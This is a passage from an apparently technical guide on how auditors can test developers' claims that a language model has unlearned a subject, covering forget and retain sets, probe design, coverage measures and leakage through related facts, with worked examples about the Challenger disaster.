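6. The auditor writes new probes for the subtopics that either side missed, and tests again.

If the auditor reads the forget set before writing the probes, the probes will tend to follow its topics. A subtopic the developer overlooked will then probably be missing from the test too.

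The auditor also loses a way to estimate what both sides missed. If the auditor independently lists 40 subtopics and the forget set has 50, with 30 in common, the ecologists' calculation suggests that about seven are missing from both. Now suppose the auditor reads the forget set first and copies ten more of its subtopics. The combined list still has 60, but the estimated total falls from 67 to

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{40} = 62.5$$

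The number of missing subtopics seems to have fallen from seven to two or three, although nobody has found a new one. If an auditor has already seen the forget set, a colleague who hasn't seen it should write the probes.

### Four cases

Suppose a developer claims that its model has lost all knowledge of the Challenger disaster. Each subtopic may be in the developer's forget set, the auditor's probes, both, or neither.

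| Example | In the forget set | In the auditor's probes | What it means if the model still knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failed seal | Yes | Yes | Incomplete removal |
| The inquiry | No | Yes | The developer drew its target too narrowly |
| The cold weather | Yes | No | The auditor has a blind spot |
| The break in shuttle flights | No | No | Nobody has tested this gap |

If the model still knows about the inquiry, the written target may have been fine. The developer narrowed it when choosing texts for the forget set, perhaps without noticing, and a better unlearning method would not reliably fix that.

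The auditor's score doesn't cover cold weather, so it can't show whether the model has lost its knowledge of that subtopic. Questions written from the developer's texts would test only the facts in those texts, so it is better to give a colleague just the name of the subtopic and have them write the questions.

The auditor cannot find the break in shuttle flights by comparing the two lists, because neither includes it. The auditor needs another source, such as the index of a book about the accident or an expert who worked on neither list.

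Good results also need careful interpretation. If the unlearned model fails questions on a subtopic that the forget set leaves out, the unlearning may have spread to that subtopic, as RMU's did to introductory virology. Or the original model may never have known the answers, which is why the auditor tests both models.

A correct answer on a covered subtopic doesn't always mean that removal was incomplete. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained on TOFU without the forget set. A considerable portion of its answers contained the target knowledge anyway, possibly because TOFU's invented authors resemble each other. Whether such an answer counts against the developer depends on whether the written target names documents or facts.

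### Using the retain set to settle disputes

Suppose the auditor asks which company built Challenger's boosters, the unlearned model answers correctly, and the developer objects that this is ordinary knowledge about the shuttle. If the written target makes clear whether the model should have forgotten this fact, the auditor should follow it. Often the target is unclear, but the retain set can then show what the developer intended before the disagreement.

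If the retain set includes the fact, the developer was trying to keep it, so the auditor should take the question out of the target score and use it as a control. If the forget set includes the fact, the developer was trying to remove it and the objection fails. If both sets include it, the developer trained the model both to keep the fact and to forget it. This may be common, since Jiang and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in two forget sets also appeared in the matching retain sets. If neither set includes the fact and the target doesn't mention it, the dispute remains unresolved, and the auditor should report the score with and without the question.

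The written target takes precedence over the retain set. If the target clearly covers the boosters and the retain set includes a text about who built them, that text may be why the model can still name the builder. The developer should remove the text from the retain set and repeat the unlearning.

This use of the retain set depends on the hash from step 2, because otherwise a developer could wait for the test results and then add every fact the model had failed to forget. A fact in the retain set is good evidence of intent if it appears in a question that someone wrote to mark the boundary, but weak evidence if it only occurs somewhere in a large collection of encyclopedia articles, because the developer may never have noticed it. Peleg and colleagues criticize a benchmark that took its boundary from a graph of facts built by a language model, since this can put facts to forget in the retain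 set and facts to keep in the forget set. Matching facts by program is also approximate. Jiang and colleagues point out that two facts that look identical can mean different things in different contexts, so a person should read both passages before deciding a dispute.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor divides a field into ten subtopics and writes 40 four-option probes for each, keeping only questions that the original model answered correctly. The developer's forget set covers seven of the ten subtopics. The developer reports that the unlearned model scores 27 percent on the developer's test, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

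| Subtopics | Probes | Correct (%) | Standard error (points) | Points above the developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven in the forget set | 280 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 |
| Three not in the forget set | 120 | 66 | 4.3 | 39 |
| All ten | 400 | 46.4 | 2.4 | 19.4 |

The standard error for a share $p$ of $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the score. The overall gap of 19.4 points splits into two parts, one for each group of subtopics:

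$$0.7\,(38-27) + 0.3\,(66-27) = 7.7 + 11.7 = 19.4$$

The 7.7 points come from new questions about subtopics that the forget set covers. The model can still answer some of these questions after unlearning, so the developer should train on more varied questions, run the unlearning for longer, or use another method. The other 11.7 points come from three subtopics with no forget texts. For these, the developer has to add forget texts, along with retain texts on related harmless subjects, or withdraw its claim about them.

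Neither repair is enough alone. If new texts lowered the three missing subtopics to 38 percent, the overall score would also be 38 percent. If the developer instead lowered the seven covered subtopics to 27 percent and left the others alone, the overall score would be 38.7 percent.

If the developer's 27 percent is exact, the two parts have standard errors of about 2.0 and 1.3 points, so both are clearly above zero. But the difference between them is only 4 points, with a standard error of 2.4, so the auditor can't be sure that missing texts are the larger problem. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than these figures suggest because probes on the same subtopic are not fully independent.

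The 7.7 points could arise because the model can answer questions about the same facts in other wordings, or because it retains facts that the developer's texts on those subtopics leave out. The auditor can distinguish these causes by rewording the developer's questions. If the model scored 31 percent on the reworded questions, wording would account for about 4 of the 11 points on the covered subtopics. The other 7 would come from different facts, or from probes that are easier for other reasons.

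The overall score also depends on the auditor's choice to give every subtopic 40 probes. If the three missing subtopics made up only a tenth of the field and the auditor weighted them accordingly, the overall score would be 40.8 percent instead of 46.4. The scores for the two groups don't depend on this weighting, so the auditor should always report them separately. With only 40 probes, each subtopic's score has a standard error of nearly 8 points, which is too large to rank the subtopics within a group.

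### Measuring coverage

"Seven of ten subtopics" is a crude measure, because one text is enough for a subtopic to count. A program could measure the texts instead. *From Domains to Instances* does this for BiForget, its procedure for having a model write its own forget set. A separate program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

The study measures relevance by sampling 1,000 texts from a forget set, taking those closest to the subject, and calculating how far their center lies from that of the subject's keyword. It measures diversity with a score called remote-clique, which is higher when the texts in a set differ more from each other. The table compares several forget sets, including one that Zhu and colleagues made by filtering. The last column gives Llama 3 8B's scores on the matching WMDP questions after RMU. Before RMU,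 the model scored 71.1 percent on biology and 47.2 percent on computer security.

| Forget set | Distance from subject (lower is closer) | Diversity (higher is more varied) | Score after RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, official WMDP papers | 44.40 | 0.1365 | 28.4 |
| Biology, BiForget | 19.86 | 0.3631 | 26.5 |
| Biology, filtered texts | 37.00 | 0.3366 | 55.8 |
| Computer security, official WMDP texts | 9.00 | 0.1690 | 26.3 |
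| Computer security, BiForget | 49.37 | 0.3240 | 28.6 |

An auditor couldn't have used either measure, closeness to the subject or diversity, to predict which set would work. BiForget's biology set was closer to the subject and far more diverse than the official papers, and it worked slightly better. The filtered set was also closer to the subject and more than twice as diverse, but it worked much worse than the official papers. In computer security, BiForget's texts were nearly twice as diverse as the official ones but removed slightly less knowledge. The official biology papers had an advantage because they were the source of the test questions, but allowing for that doesn't change the conclusion.

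The distances may also be distorted, because the study measures them after reducing the embeddings to two dimensions. In the original space, the similarity to computer security is 0.80 for the official texts and 0.76 for BiForget's, a much smaller difference than between the two-dimensional distances of 9.00 and 49.37.

A more basic problem is that varied texts can repeat the same facts. The program would rate a news report, a poem and a children's story about Challenger's crew as diverse, although they might contain only one fact between them. Twenty-five plain sentences of the same form could cover all 25 Challenger facts and still be rated repetitive. When the study used a model to rephrase statements about TOFU's invented authors while keeping their meaning, diversity on the smallest set rose from 0.4354 to 0.5471. Fact coverage shouldn't have changed, because rephrasing adds no facts.

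A diversity score can also fail to register a missing topic. BiForget stops writing when the average difference between its texts settles down. For $n$ texts with embeddings $\mathbf{h}_i$, this average is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 for texts that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose someone adds one text on a topic that the set had missed, and its average difference from the existing texts is $d$. The average then changes by

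$$\Delta D = \frac{2(d-D)}{n+1}$$

With 10,000 texts, $D = 0.36$ and $d = 1$, the change is about 0.0001, below BiForget's stopping threshold of 0.001. The procedure could therefore stop without ever covering the topic.

Coverage of facts needs a list of facts. If $T$ is the list of facts that fall under the written target and $F$ is the set of facts in the forget set, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F \cap T|}{|T|}$$

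and the auditor can do the same calculation for the probes. Jiang and colleagues' fact graph lists only the forget set's own facts, so the auditor should build $T$ from reference works and add the facts that each side found. The list will never be complete for a large field, and the true coverage is then probably lower than the calculated one.

Distances between texts can help an auditor predict over-forgetting, the damage that unlearning does to other knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) predicts this damage before any unlearning, using only the forget set and the test data. Across two families of models and three unlearning methods, damage shrank with distance from the forget set but was still visible well outside it. Comparisons between the forget set and the test data, such as the distance between their centers, predicted the damage better than properties of either set alone. An auditor with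 the forget set can use such distances to decide where control questions are most needed.

### Facts that give other facts away

Even if a forget set includes every fact in the target, the model may retain other facts that imply them. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented family. A model unlearns that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but retains the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and that he is Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can work out that Wyatt is Camila's child.

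They call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from what remains. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts it lost, and $R$ a set of rules such as "a husband's child is also his wife's child". Let $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ be everything that follows from the remaining facts by these rules. The fact $k$ is deeply unlearned if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then tried to make them unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Unlearning a relationship deeply, so that the model can't deduce it from other facts, could require removing more than ten facts. No method removed 80 percent of the necessary facts while preserving 80 percent of the others. In the best case, gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, removing 80 percent of the necessary facts also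 removed 23 percent of the others. Removing 80 percent may not be enough anyway, because the model can still deduce the relationship if one set of facts that implies it remains.

Real facts leak in the same way, though the inferences are less certain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* tested 200 facts per model. One model seemed to have lost the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It retained the claims that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. A language model used as a judge inferred the lost fact from these two claims, although they only strongly suggest it. When the study counted such related facts, the measured effectiveness of unlearning fell by at least 20 percent in most settings, and by more than 30 percent in over half. Some of these percentages exaggerate the difference because the unlearning had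 hardly worked to begin with. In one case the score fell by 74 percent, but only from 0.027 to 0.007, on a scale where 1 is complete success.

The developer could add all the supporting facts to the forget set, but this can do a lot of harm. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried this with 100 facts about Harry Potter characters, and also tried a compromise called a minimum cut. A chain of reasoning needs all of its facts, so removing one breaks it. The minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain they found, where facts the model is more confident about weigh more. In the Challenger case, the clock times of liftoff and breakup together reveal the 73 seconds, so the developer would need to remove only one of them.

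The table gives results for Gemma4-31B with NPO and training on a retain set. Effectiveness is how much the chains weakened, and the last column shows the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Facts in the forget set | Effectiveness | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

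The minimum cut kept most of the nearby knowledge but left many chains at least partly intact. On Qwen3.5-27B there was less to gain, since training on the targets alone already scored about 0.8 with four of the five methods. The minimum cut raised every method to between 0.88 and 0.94. The effectiveness score somewhat favors the larger forget sets, because it measures the model's confidence in supporting facts, which those sets train it to forget. The approach's average effectiveness on Qwen also fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

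An auditor should therefore include several kinds of question that take more than one step of reasoning. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote six kinds in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. One kind is the chained question, such as asking on which continent a person held citizenship without naming the country. After unlearning with the task vector method, Llama-3.1-8B lost 63.5 percent of its original accuracy on chained questions, but only 27.6 percent on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Multi-step questions don't always reveal more remaining knowledge than direct ones. After unlearning with RMU, the same model lost only 22 percent of its original accuracy on direct questions but 88 percent on questions that combine several conditions, so an auditor who used only the latter would have greatly overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

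Probes that never use the names in the forget set are particularly useful. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes a person by one fact and asks the model to pick out another fact about the same person. After unlearning, Qwen3-8B still correctly answered between 58 and 69 percent of the questions it had got right before, depending on the method, and its written reasoning named the supposedly forgotten person in about nine cases out of ten. Its accuracy on people it was meant to remember also dropped, to between 74 and 77 percent, so much of the decline was general damage. An auditor who can see a model's reasoning should search it for the forgotten names, even when the final answer is wrong.

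The auditor can't test every chain, and the best place to start depends on the unlearning method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) scored each question by how closely the people and things in it are connected with the rest of the subject. When unlearning trained the model to give generic answers, it recalled well-connected facts more often than isolated ones (correlations between 0.16 and 0.33). When unlearning used gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, the model recalled well-connected facts less often (correlations between −0.14 and −0.25). These correlations are weak, but the change of sign appeared in all eight combinations of model and subject. An auditor who plans to test the best-connected facts first should therefore ask the developer which method it used.

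Supporting facts also belong on the shared list of subtopics. For each important target fact, the auditor can list the facts from which someone could infer it and check which of the developer's sets contains them. If the retain set protects the clock times of both Challenger's launch and its breakup, the model is likely to keep revealing that the flight lasted 73 seconds, however well the unlearning works. The developer and the auditor then have to decide which of these facts the model may keep.

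### When the developer discloses no sets

Without the developer's sets, the auditor can't directly tell whether the removal was incomplete or the target was too narrow, though the scores for each subtopic give a hint. In the invented example, seven subtopics would score around 38 percent and three around 66, and with 40 probes per subtopic the auditor could mostly tell the two groups apart. But a high score could mean that the developer had no texts on the subtopic, that the retain set protected it, or that the method failed there.

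The auditor can then finish testing, give the developer the names of the high-scoring subtopics, and ask whether the forget set had any texts on each. A yes or no is enough to choose between the two repairs and reveals nothing hazardous. The developer could lie, but a hash of the forget set taken before the test would let a regulator check the answer later.

If the developer won't answer even that, the auditor can have a second team build a substitute forget set. One way is to use BiForget's first stage, in which the team asks the original model to list points about the subject, then prompts it about each point several times with different amounts of randomness. The team must not see the auditor's probes, so that its list of subtopics is independent. *From Domains to Instances* says this method can cover a subject unevenly and works less well where the model knows little, as in computer security.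 The substitute helps the auditor find subtopics the probes miss, but it can't show what the developer trained on.

Disputes over scope are harder to settle without a retain set, because the auditor and developer have only the written target to consult. Suppose the developer in the example objects to 30 of the 400 probes, all of which the unlearned model answered correctly. Leaving them out lowers the score from 46 to 42 percent. The auditor should publish both figures along with the developer's objection, since both are far above the 27 percent the developer reported.
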